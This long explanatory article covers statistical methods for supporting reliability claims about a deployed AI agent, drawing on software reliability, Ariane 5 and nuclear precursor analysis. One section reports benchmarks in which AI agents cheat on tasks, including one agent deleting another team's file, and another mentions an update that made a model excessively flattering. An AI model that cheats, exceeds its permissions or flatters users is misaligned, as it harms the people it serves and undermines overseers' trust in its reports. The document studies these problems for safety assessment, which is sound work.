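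The company can limit the damage by capping what the simulation contributes. A valid e-value remains valid when capped, because the cap can only lower its expected value. With a cap of 5, the field evidence must reach at least 4 for the product to reach 20. An unsafe agent then has at most a 25% chance of passing, even if the simulation is worthless. A cap of 2 reduces that to 10%. Keeping it at 5% requires the field evidence to reach 20 on its own.

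With three or more independent sources, the company can instead use the method that Wang and Owen study, which drops the strongest result and multiplies the rest. The error rate then stays within 5% as long as at most one source is biased, even if nobody knows which one. This guarantee would not hold if two of the sources were simulators built on the same mistaken assumption.

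## Deciding how much old evidence counts after a change

An old record can also become biased evidence about the current system, because the system or its surroundings may have changed since the company collected it. The bias can be large even when the software has not changed.

### How a new mix of tasks changes the failure rate

Suppose the AI agent fails on 0.2 in 10,000 simple requests and 5 in 10,000 complicated ones. Its overall failure rate per 10,000 tasks is

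(share of simple requests × 0.2) + (share of complicated requests × 5)

If 5% of requests are complicated, the rate is 0.44, well within the limit of 1. Then the company opens the agent to corporate clients, and the share of complicated requests rises to 30%. The rate is now 1.64, although the agent handles each type of request as well as before.

The company knows what share of requests is of each type, but not the agent's failure rate on either. Complicated requests have become six times as common and simple ones less common. If the failure rate on each type is unchanged, the overall rate cannot have risen more than sixfold, so the company can multiply the upper bound from its old record by six and apply it to the new mix. The bound from 100,000 clean tasks under the old mix then becomes the bound that about 16,700 clean tasks would give under the new one.

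If the company had tested the agent on equal numbers of simple and complicated requests, no later mix of the two could more than double the failure rate. Bishop (2013) reports a similar result for the branches of a program in a mailing-list post, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*. A very different pattern of use can greatly increase the failure rate, but the increase is much smaller if testers deliberately covered the branches evenly. Ordinary use rarely covers them evenly, though use in several different settings comes closer.

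If the old record lacks a type of request, that type's old share is zero, and the method can't limit how far the failure rate could rise. Requests of the same type can also become harder after the change. For example, a complicated request from a corporate client may be harder than one from a private customer. Bishop calls it "pretty tricky" to show that two environments are the same.

### Ariane 5

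On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to navigation software that engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

One part of this software aligned the navigation unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that crews could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. They did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

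While it ran, the software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The developers had found seven variables that might overflow. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three could not get large enough. That was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. The number overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

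More flights of Ariane 4 would not have exposed the fault because its inputs did not overlap with Ariane 5's, as Ladkin pointed out in the exchange that Bishop joined. A ground test with Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have exposed the fault, but the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. In 1992 they also decided to use simulated navigation units in the tests of the whole flight system. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that it was risky to assume that service on Ariane 4 had validated the unit.

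### Discarding, reusing or carrying over

After a change, an assessor can discard the old record, reuse all of it or carry part of it over.

IEC 61508 in effect requires the assessor to discard evidence from before the change, because the standard accepts past service only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that this is too strict, since small changes seldom reduce reliability drastically. The AI company's betting test also needs at least 38 days of clean service, so if the company replaces its model every three months and discards the old evidence each time, it would have no support for its claim during at least 38 of every 90 days. Reusing the whole record is too lenient, because a long clean record from the old version can hide failures by the new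 one.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises this all-or-nothing practice. In its approach, as in several earlier papers, the assessor states how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old, and this confidence becomes one of the inputs to conservative Bayesian inference.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, wrote the belief as

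P(new failure rate ≤ old failure rate) = c

Confidence that a new system is no worse than the old one supports very little on its own. Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The new system's expected failure probability could still be about 10%, because there is a 10% chance that it is worse, and it might then fail every time. A little testing greatly reduces this worst-case figure. If the assessor is 99% sure that the old rate is at most 1 in 1,000, ten demands without a failure lower the figure to 0.5%, and 1,000 lower it to just over 0.1%. Further testing cannot lower it below 0.1%, because the new system may be no better than the old one.

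An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use their beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues showed that this is optimistic, even though it looks cautious. In one of their examples, the assessor expects the old system to fail about 10 times in 10,000 demands. After the new system handles 10,000 demands without a failure, this prior gives an expected rate of 0.8 failures per 10,000, whereas the worst case is 1.4. Failure-free tests rule out terrible systems more effectively than mediocre ones. In the worst case, the new system is mediocre wherever the old one would have been terrible, so the tests lower the expected failure rate by less.

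### When more old data lower confidence

Suppose the AI company's assessor is 90% confident that each version of the agent fails on at most 1 in 100,000 tasks, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the new version meets its limit of 1 in 10,000. The formula that Salako and colleagues derived gives these requirements:

| Clean tasks by the old version | Clean tasks needed from the new version |
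|---|---|
| Old record ignored | 8,300 |
| 10,000 | 5,800 |
| 22,000 | 4,800 |
| 50,000 | 6,900 |
| 100,000 | 12,300 |

The old version's record helps at first because it lowers the chance that both versions are bad. Beyond about 22,000 tasks it starts to hurt, because the longer the old version goes without failing, the more likely it is to be nearly perfect, and a nearly perfect version is hard to match. The assessor's stated beliefs allow a 5% chance that the old version was perfect and the new one just misses its limit.

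Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a belief, but nothing the assessor has stated excludes it. Evidence about the old version could exclude it. Few people think a language model never makes a serious mistake. If the assessor could show that the old version's failure rate was at least 1 in 100,000, a longer record for the old version would keep reducing the number of tasks required, towards about 1,200.

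The belief also has to be strong. If the assessor were only 80% confident that the new version is no worse, which is less than the 90% confidence in each version separately, the old record would not reduce the requirement.

### Similar beliefs, different conclusions

An assessor might express 95% confidence in any of these statements:

- The new version is no worse than the old one.
- However good or bad the old version is, the new one is no worse.
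- The old version meets its limit, and the new one is no worse.

The table above follows from the plain statement that the new version is no worse than the old one. Adding "however good or bad the old version is" makes the statement much stronger, because a long clean record can then no longer lower confidence in it. If we have 95% confidence in this stronger statement, and the old record gives 99% confidence that the old version meets its limit, then confidence that the new version meets the limit is at least 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%, before it has completed any tasks.

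The statement that also says the old version meets its limit gives 95% confidence in the new version from the start, because its two parts together imply that the new version meets the limit. An assessor needs evidence for each part, or they are just assuming that the new version meets the limit. If the assessor has 95% confidence in each part separately, they can be sure of only 90% confidence in both together.

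Which statement the company can justify depends on its evidence. If it built the new version with a better process, that supports only the plain statement, since a good process occasionally produces a bad system. If it instead keeps the same model and adds an independent check that can block refunds, the new version should fail only on tasks where the old one would also have failed, whatever the old failure rate was. Some doubt remains, because added safety features have occasionally made systems less safe. Salako and colleagues call it "unethical and dangerous" to choose whichever statement gives the most favourable result.

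### From winter to summer driving

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example in which an automated vehicle moves from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer driving in the same city. For each period, the assessor is 80% confident that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in spring and summer, because adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 9% of driving then, compared with 14% in autumn and winter.

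According to the paper, 200 failure-free summer scenarios give 84% confidence that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to 90%. Those winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

The exchange rate is plausible, but the confidence figures look too high. For the same beliefs, the methods in Salako and colleagues' paper give about 83% and 85%. Under those methods, confidence also peaks at about 2,200 winter scenarios and then falls.

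The 90% is a judgement that the change in adverse scenarios supports but cannot determine. If the vehicle's failure rates in adverse and ordinary scenarios stay the same, the new mix can raise its overall rate by at most 6%, even if the assessor is wrong about which scenarios are harder. The main doubt is whether those failure rates will stay the same, since ordinary summer scenarios might, for example, involve more cyclists.

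### When the model itself changes

The vehicle in that example keeps the same software, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Replacing an AI model can change its failure rate on every type of task at once, so knowing the share of each type no longer limits how much the overall failure rate could rise.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, shows how widely models can differ. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating rates in December 2026 ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

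Models from the same developer differed too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1% (interval 1.2% to 7.8%). Gray Swan's rates for two of Google's November releases were 8.0% and 18.6%. The scenarios test for cheating, so these are not failure rates in service. But a company that switched between two such models from the same developer could not assume its old record still applied.

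Behaviour can also stay much the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the results for three OpenAI models: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs per model, differences this small could easily be chance. AISI describes its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. It thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, which outsiders usually cannot inspect.

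New instructions can change behavior, much as a new model can. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with and without orders not to cheat. The strictest wording cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more when told not to, which a company that saw only the average would have missed.

### What could justify "no worse"

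A good history of updates gives some support for counting old evidence after the next update. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) treats each program as a random draw from all those that a development process could produce, so earlier products are evidence about the process. If a company's last five updates were all no worse than the versions they replaced, it can be 95% confident only that more than 55% of the updates its process produces are no worse. Raising the 55% to 95% would take 59 such updates in a row, or nearly 15 years at four a year. AI developers also change their training methods too often for all 59 to come from one process.

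Shared components give stronger support if they prevent the failures in question. If ordinary code caps refunds and the company doesn't change that code, a new model should not be able to exceed the cap. The company still has to check that the parts work together. If the code reads amounts in cents and the new model writes them in dollars, the code will treat a $600 refund as $6. Littlewood and colleagues warn that even a more reliable component can make the whole system less reliable if its specification misrepresents what the system needs.

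Regression tests run the new version on stored tasks, including some the old version handled well and some it failed. They can quickly reveal a large deterioration, but only in behaviour that someone thought to test. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI, its usual tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release.

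In side-by-side running, the old version serves customers on live tasks while the new one proposes actions that nobody carries out. Suppose the two versions differ on 600 of 30,000 tasks. Staff need to review only those 600, because the new version cannot be worse where both would do the same thing. If staff find no new serious failure, they can be 95% confident that the update adds at most 1 serious failure per 10,000 tasks. This method protects customers from the new version's mistakes and reduces review work, but it takes as many tasks as a direct test of the new version. It also becomes less realistic after the two versions first disagree on a task, because the customer responds only to the old one.

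A staged release gives the new version to a few customers first, which limits the harm but slows the collection of evidence. If the new version handles 5% of the AI company's tasks, or 50 a day, meeting even the smallest requirement in the table above, 4,800 clean tasks, would take 96 days. The company would probably have replaced the model again by then, so a small first stage is useful mainly for catching updates that make the agent much worse.

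### Signs that field data no longer inform

A drift alarm may respond only after failures have become more common. Several other measurements can show earlier that a record has lost its value. The company should decide in advance how large a change in each measurement would make it stop adding to the old count and reassess what that count supports.

| Sign | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|
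| The mix of tasks has shifted | Each type's current share divided by its share in the record; the largest result is the most that the shift could have multiplied the failure rate |
| New kinds of input are arriving | Share of tasks that match no recorded type or contain values outside the recorded range |
| Most of the record predates a change | Tasks completed since the last change to the model, its instructions or its tools |
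| The new version behaves differently | Share of stored tasks on which the old and new versions take different actions |
| Monitoring has become better or worse | Share of planted failures that it catches, before and after the change |
| Staff are preventing more failures | Share of the agent's actions that staff block or correct |
| Minor failures have changed | Weekly rate of each type of minor failure |
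| The record is suspiciously clean | Number of failures that even a good system should have had; if it is three or more and the log has none, the log may be faulty |

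## Updating a reliability claim after a fault is fixed

Suppose the AI agent has its first serious failure on day 12, when it pays a $600 refund twice, and engineers fix the cause that afternoon. The company could keep the failure in its count, as if the repair had changed nothing. It could discard the record and start a new count with the repaired agent. Or it could fit a reliability growth model, which uses the spacing of past failures to estimate how much repairs have lowered the failure rate.

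### Keeping the count or starting again

In an ordinary test at 95% confidence, the limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 tasks with no failure or about 47,400 with one. The agent has completed 12,000 tasks, so if the company keeps the failure in the count, it needs another 35,400 tasks without a failure, compared with 30,000 if it starts again. Starting again is therefore more lenient here, even though it gives no credit for the first 12 days. It is stricter only if the failure comes after about task 17,400.

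Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, worked on this problem after discussions about a nuclear reactor's protection software. The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so any test failure would mean a repair and a new test. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test.

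The target was a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, which takes about 4,600 demands without a failure or about 6,600 with one. If the software fails on its 1,000th demand, the repaired version should therefore run about 5,600 more, which is a longer test than the original. If it fails on the very last demand, about 2,000 more are enough. Restarting the count after the repair would take about 4,600 more in either case. The two approaches require the same amount of further testing when the failure comes on demand 2,033. An early failure suggests poor software, and restarting the count ignores that evidence.

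The order of the demands matters too. Testers on the reactor project ran them in batches, such as all the pipe breaks together, so the first failure they saw might not have been the first in a random order. They therefore had to finish the whole set after a failure. If one of the 4,602 demands failed, they would have to run 2,033 more, and if one of those failed, another 1,767.

Littlewood and Wright prefer to state the target as a prediction, such as the earlier example of a 99% chance of surviving 46 more demands. One failure then roughly doubles the total number of test demands required, so the repaired software always needs a longer test than the one it failed, even if the failure came on the last demand.

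Both rules are Bayesian, and neither limits how often bad software passes. Suppose the true failure probability is exactly 1 in 1,000 and the repairs do not lower it. Under the rule based on a 99% bound, the software has a 1% chance of passing at the first attempt, but about a 2.4% chance of passing by the fourth. The chance rises because each attempt is another look at the data, as with daily checking.

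The betting test avoids this if the capital carries over from one version to the next. If the bet is that the failure probability is a fifth of the limit, and the threshold is 100, the software needs about 5,750 demands without a failure or about 7,760 with one failure. The result applies to the average failure probability over all the versions. It also applies to the latest version if no repair made the software worse, which the company has to argue separately.

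### What growth models assume

Growth models give credit for the repair itself, which neither way of counting does. The main models make different assumptions about what a repair achieves. In the table, t is the exposure so far, and the other letters are constants that the analyst estimates from the failures.

| Model | Failure rate | Effect of a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | φ × (N − k) after k repairs | Removes one of N faults, all equally likely to cause a failure |
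| Goel–Okumoto | a × b × exp(−b × t) | The same, but the number of faults at the start is uncertain, with average a |
| Musa–Okumoto | r ÷ (1 + r × θ × t) | Early repairs help most, and the supply of faults never runs out |
| Crow–AMSAA | c × β × t^(β − 1) | The rate follows a smooth trend, with no separate term for each repair |
| Littlewood–Verrall | Random, with average α ÷ (u + v × i) before failure i | Usually lowers the rate, but can raise it |

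Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto assume that every repair is perfect. Musa–Okumoto does not track individual faults, but its failure rate can only fall. Crow–AMSAA allows for a general decline in reliability, with the system improving if the parameter β is below 1 and deteriorating if it is above 1 (JMP, 2026). But its failure rate follows a smooth curve, so it cannot represent one bad repair in an otherwise good series. Of these models, only Littlewood–Verrall can, because it treats the failure rate after each repair as a random draw from a distribution that usually shifts downwards.

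All five need a sensible measure of exposure. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, reports substantial evidence that growth models work better when they use a program's running time instead of calendar time. For the AI agent, that means counting tasks instead of weeks, since a holiday week with few tasks would otherwise look like an improvement. Lyu also notes that the forecasts hold only if the software's use does not change radically.

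### A worked example

Suppose a program fails at 10, 30, 70, 150 and 310 hours in a 1,000-hour test, and engineers repair it each time. To estimate the Crow–AMSAA shape, β, divide the number of failures by the sum of ln(1,000 ÷ failure time):

β = 5 ÷ (4.61 + 3.51 + 2.66 + 1.90 + 1.17) ≈ 0.36

The estimated failure rate at the end of the test is β times the average rate:

0.36 × 5 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.0018 per hour

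The program is almost certainly improving. If its failure rate had been constant, five failures would have come this early only about 0.2% of the time.

The 690 failure-free hours since the last repair give a 95% upper bound of 0.0043 failures per hour by the rule of three. The model's figure of 0.0018 is a best estimate, so it does not lower the rate the company can claim. The model's 95% upper bound is about 0.0051, which supports a weaker claim than the failure-free hours alone. Counting all five failures as if the repairs had changed nothing gives a bound of 0.0105.

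ReliaSoft's *Unbiasing Beta for the Crow-AMSAA (NHPP) Model* states that the usual estimate of β is too high, especially with few failures. Here, the standard correction multiplies that estimate by 4/5, which lowers the estimated rate to about 0.0014. If an analyst makes this correction without reporting a bound, the program will look even safer.

The choice of model matters far more. Fitting four of the models to the same five failures gives these estimates:

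| Model | Estimated failure rate at 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | 0 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 0.000007 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 0.0011 |
| Crow–AMSAA | 0.0018 |

In the best-fitting version of Jelinski–Moranda, the program started with exactly five faults and now has none. The more optimistic models also fit the data better, as measured by how probable they make the observed failure times. An analyst who chose the model with the best fit would therefore conclude that the program is perfect. (Littlewood–Verrall has too many constants for five failures to determine.)

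Long extrapolations are even more sensitive. In *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, Perrone (2024) used a form of Crow–AMSAA to estimate how far driverless cars must drive before fatal failures become rare enough. If the failure rate falls with the 0.5 power of mileage, they must drive 4 trillion miles. With the 0.3 power, they must drive about 10^21 miles, or 250 million times as far. Perrone, who heads a driverless-vehicle company, assumed both powers instead of fitting them to data, so the calculation is useful only as a warning.

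### How little one repair may achieve

The value of a repair depends on how often the fault would have caused failures. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published data on this for nine of the company's most widely used products. Cobb and Mills (1990) reprint the figures in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*. A third of the repairs were for faults that would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. The faults in the next group would each cause a failure once in 1,580 years. Together, the two groups accounted for 61.6% of the repairs but only 2.9% of the failures that a typical user would see. Another 1.4% of the repairs were for faults that caused more than half of the failures such a user would see.

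Faults that cause failures in service are more likely to be the ones that cause them often, so repairing a fault after a real failure improves reliability more, on average, than repairing one found in code review. But a single failure is weak evidence of how often its fault would have caused another. Littlewood and Wright cite Adams's data for this reason, and conclude that the only safe assumption is that even a perfect repair brings no improvement.

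Removing a failure from the record once engineers have fixed its cause can make a system appear to meet a limit that it exceeds. Suppose the AI agent has 1,000 small faults, each of which causes a serious failure once in 5 million tasks. Its overall failure rate is 2 in 10,000, twice the limit. In 30,000 tasks it has about six failures, almost certainly from six different faults. Engineers repair all six faults perfectly, which lowers the rate only to 1.99 in 10,000. If the company removed the six failures from the record, it would have 30,000 tasks with no recorded failures and could claim to meet its limit.

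Repairs can also fail, as Waymo's school-bus fix apparently did, or make the software worse. Cobb and Mills say that Adams traced most failures to mistakes programmers had made while fixing something else. Littlewood and Wright admit that their rules do not cover a repair that makes the software much worse, and that such a repair would not be easy to model.

Some methods allow for partial repairs. A handbook from CSIAC (2013), a US Defense Department information centre, describes projection models that use a "fix effectiveness factor", the share of a fault's failure rate that its repair removes. With a factor of 0.8, a fault that caused 1 failure in 50,000 tasks would now cause 1 in 250,000. These models work better than smooth curves when engineers make many repairs at once. However, someone has to supply the factor, and the company's engineers have an incentive to choose a high one.

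### A bound that needs only the number of faults

A different approach avoids guessing how often each fault strikes. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, start with a fault that causes failures at rate λ. It goes unnoticed through an exposure of T with probability exp(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is

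λ × exp(−λT)

A frequent fault has probably shown itself by then, and a rare one does little harm. The worst case lies in between, at λ = 1/T, where the contribution is 1/(e × T), with e ≈ 2.718. A program that began with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

N ÷ (e × T)

If the AI agent started with 20 faults, it would need about 74,000 tasks to bring this bound down to 1 in 10,000. The bound does not depend on how many failures occurred. It assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, that the faults affect separate inputs, and that engineers repair each fault perfectly at its first failure without affecting the others. If each fault causes three failures before engineers fix it, the bound triples, and the agent needs about 221,000 tasks to reach 1 in 10,000.

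The formula bounds the average failure rate, which is a weaker guarantee than a 95% bound on the rate itself. If the system started with a single fault of the worst kind, there is a 37% chance that the fault remains and the true failure rate is 2.7 times the formula's value.

The bound is also pessimistic because it assumes every fault has the worst possible rate, whereas the rates of Adams's faults varied widely. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, argue that such variation is to be expected. A program reaches each piece of code through a series of branches, so the chance of reaching it is a product of many probabilities, and such products tend to follow a log-normal distribution. They found a roughly similar spread among known faults in a 10,000-line program written for the European Space Agency. For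 complex software, allowing for the spread lowers the bound by a factor of two or three.

An estimate of N has to come from elsewhere, usually from the size of the program and experience with similar ones. This is difficult even for ordinary code, and for a language model it is not clear what one would count.

### Growth models and driverless cars

Companies that test driverless cars on California's public roads must report disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues applied growth models to the 528 disengagements in 51 months of Waymo's reports. After each disengagement, the models forecast the distance to the next, and the researchers checked the forecasts against what happened. Waymo published only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month.

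Most of the models were consistently biased. Goel–Okumoto was too optimistic, Littlewood–Verrall was too pessimistic, and Musa–Okumoto was the most accurate. Adjusting each model's forecasts for its past errors brought most of them into rough agreement. The best estimate at the end of the data was an even chance of another disengagement within about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

A different model did best in *Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996), which compared nine models on releases from the computer maker Tandem. The simple exponential model, which has the same form as Goel–Okumoto, predicted most accurately. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend running several models and trusting none until it has a record of good forecasts on the same product.

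Even a good record doesn't justify a safety claim, because the claim depends on the forecast after the latest update. That update might have made the car much worse, and the forecast would not change until the next failure. This delay matters little to a manager planning next month's road tests, who will soon see another disengagement, but it matters a great deal to someone assessing the risk of fatal crashes, which are much rarer.

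Disengagements also depend on the human driver, not only the car. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when they should. A company that the public judges by its disengagements also has a reason to discourage them. Either effect could reduce disengagements while the risk of a crash stayed the same or rose.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists a later study that fitted flexible curves to California's reports and concluded from the falling trend that driverless cars were becoming more reliable. The trend is real, but that conclusion needs separate evidence about drivers' behaviour and crashes. The AI company would face the same problem if it treated a fall in the number of actions that staff block as proof that its agent had become safer.

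### Whether retraining is a repair

In most growth models, a fault is a fixed set of inputs on which the software fails, and a repair removes that set and changes nothing else. Some repairs to an AI agent come close to this. If the company adds ordinary code that refuses a second refund for the same order, the agent's behaviour on other requests should hardly change.

Retraining is different because it changes numbers inside the model that affect its handling of every request. Suppose the agent has 0.8 serious failures per 10,000 tasks, of which double refunds account for 0.1. Retraining eliminates double refunds but makes every other serious failure half as likely again. The new rate is

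0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 per 10,000

The agent now breaks its limit, although it passes every test on double refunds. Even if the company knew the old rate exactly, it would need nearly 900,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a single test at the 5% significance level.

The randomness of a language model also makes it harder to confirm that retraining has fixed the original problem. If the agent paid twice on only 1 in 50 attempts at the same request, a single rerun would succeed 98% of the time even without a fix. The company would need about 150 reruns without a double payment to rule out that rate with 95% confidence, and those reruns would test only one of the many ways customers can phrase the request.

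A better test would use a varied sample of similar requests. If the retrained agent handles 3,000 of them without paying twice, it probably pays twice on fewer than 1 in 1,000. If such requests make up 1 in 1,000 tasks, double refunds then add at most 1 serious failure per million tasks. This is good evidence that the repair worked, but it doesn't show whether retraining caused other failures.

Of the models in the table, Littlewood–Verrall describes retraining best because it treats each change as a new draw that is usually, but not always, an improvement. It still assumes that past changes are a guide to the next one, which is doubtful if the company alters its training data or method each time. When Zhao and colleagues studied Waymo's data in 2019, they knew of only one growth model designed for machine learning, a modified Musa–Okumoto.

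The AI company could still fit growth models to minor failures, which are common enough to reveal a trend and to show whether its forecasts are accurate. The models would help it decide where to spend engineering time and when a version is ready for wider release. For the claim about serious failures, it should treat a retrained agent as a new version and keep the double refund in the old version's record.

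## Using near misses to judge failures not yet seen

The AI company can count serious failures and learn from the count, but some failures would do so much damage that it cannot wait for the first one. Suppose a single bad command from the agent could erase every customer's records. This has never happened, but the agent has sometimes issued such a command and a confirmation step has blocked it. Safety engineers call an event like this a near miss or a precursor. Near misses are far more common than catastrophes, so engineers hope to estimate the risk of a catastrophe by counting them. The basic equation is

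catastrophe rate = near-miss rate × probability that a near miss escalates

### What a count of near misses adds

Suppose the agent completes a million tasks and attempts forty bulk deletions, all of which the confirmation step blocks. Since none of these forty near misses escalated, the calculation behind the rule of three puts the escalation probability below 7.2% at 95% confidence. Multiplying this by 40 near misses per million tasks gives a bound of 2.9 catastrophes per million. But the rule of three already gives a bound of 3 per million from a million tasks without a catastrophe, without counting near misses.

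More near misses would not lower the bound on the catastrophe rate, because the only evidence would still be that a million tasks passed without a catastrophe. With 4,000 near misses, the bound on escalation falls to 0.075%, but the near-miss rate is a hundred times higher, so the product is again 3 per million.

The gain comes from separate evidence about how often near misses escalate. Staff could send 3,000 bulk-delete commands to the confirmation step in a copy of the system. If that step blocks them all, the escalation probability is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Forty near misses in a million tasks put the near-miss rate below 52 per million at the same confidence level. Multiplying these bounds gives about 5 catastrophes per 100 million tasks, nearly sixty times lower than the earlier bound.

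With 95% confidence in each bound, the company can claim only 90% confidence in the product of the two bounds. Restoring 95% confidence takes about 3,700 test commands and hardly changes the result. If the company recalculates the near-miss rate every day, it needs a confidence sequence. The earlier formula gives 84 near misses per million, which implies about 8 catastrophes per 100 million.

The test commands also have to resemble the agent's real ones. Sending the same command 3,000 times would show only that the confirmation step blocks that command.

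### The nuclear precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this approach since 1979 to study core damage, the partial melting of a reactor's fuel. In 1978, a review group recommended analysing precursors (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). The NRC set up its programme the following summer, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the steps. The law requires plant owners to report events that weaken safety. Reviewers compare each report with written criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and drop about 85% of the reports. For most of the rest, an analyst uses a model of the plant built from event trees. An event tree starts with a disturbance and splits into a success branch and a failure branch at each safety system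 that should respond. Every path ends in either a safe reactor or core damage. The analyst sets whatever failed in the real event to "failed", leaves everything else at its usual failure probability, and adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in core damage.

Suppose a plant loses outside power while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. If the other generator fails to start 3% of the time, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in 10% of cases, the event scores

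0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003

It would have scored 9 in 100,000 if both generators had been available and their failures were independent. The programme generally counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and as significant if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. In February 1996, a transformer fault cut off outside power at the Catawba 2 reactor, and a breaker kept one generator from supplying power for nearly two and a half hours. That event scored 2 in 1,000. Corrosion and other faults found at Davis-Besse in 2002 scored 6 in 1,000.

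The separate evidence on escalation comes from the failure probabilities of individual parts. For example, a generator may have started hundreds of times in tests even if it has never been needed in an accident.

To estimate the overall rate of core damage, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, add up the scores and divide by the years of operation:

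core damage rate ≈ sum of precursor scores ÷ reactor-years

In the first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), Minarick and Kukielka examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They estimated a rate of 23 core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 1.6 per 10,000. Wheatley and colleagues conclude that the US rate has since fallen below 1 per 10,000.

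### How well the nuclear estimates hold up

The operating record is too short to confirm that last figure. About a hundred US reactors have run for 45 years since Three Mile Island without core damage, and the rule of three turns that record into an upper limit of about 7 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. Worldwide, Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, three of them at Fukushima. The expected number would be 0.15 if the rate matched the guideline for new plants, which is 1 per 100,000 reactor-years. The worldwide record includes older designs and practices that have since improved, so it does not refute the estimate for modern US plants. But it gives good reason to distrust very low figures that come from a model alone.

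Adding up the scores can also count the same danger twice. Suppose an accident requires two safety systems to fail, and each fails independently on 1 in 100 demands. In 10,000 demands, they should fail together about once. But each system should also fail alone about a hundred times, and each of these failures scores 1 in 100, so the near misses add up to about two accidents, even without counting the joint failure. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compared this method with three alternatives on data from 1990 to 1993, but could not measure any method's error because nobody knows the true rate.

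Other errors make the estimate too low. An event tree that treats two generators as independent will underestimate the risk if one cause can disable both. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, assume that 2% to 20% of failures within a safety system have a shared cause. At 10%, two generators that each fail 3% of the time would fail together about four times as often as if their failures were independent. Ayoub and colleagues also say that most models leave out causes that affect a whole plant, such as poor procedures or a poor safety culture. Their simplified models include such causes and agree well with detailed models, but this comparison doesn't test them against real failures.

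The trees can also omit a path. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the regulator's models missed 30% of US precursors between 2000 and 2010. That industry has decades of experience and detailed models of every plant, so an AI company drawing its first event tree would probably miss a larger share.

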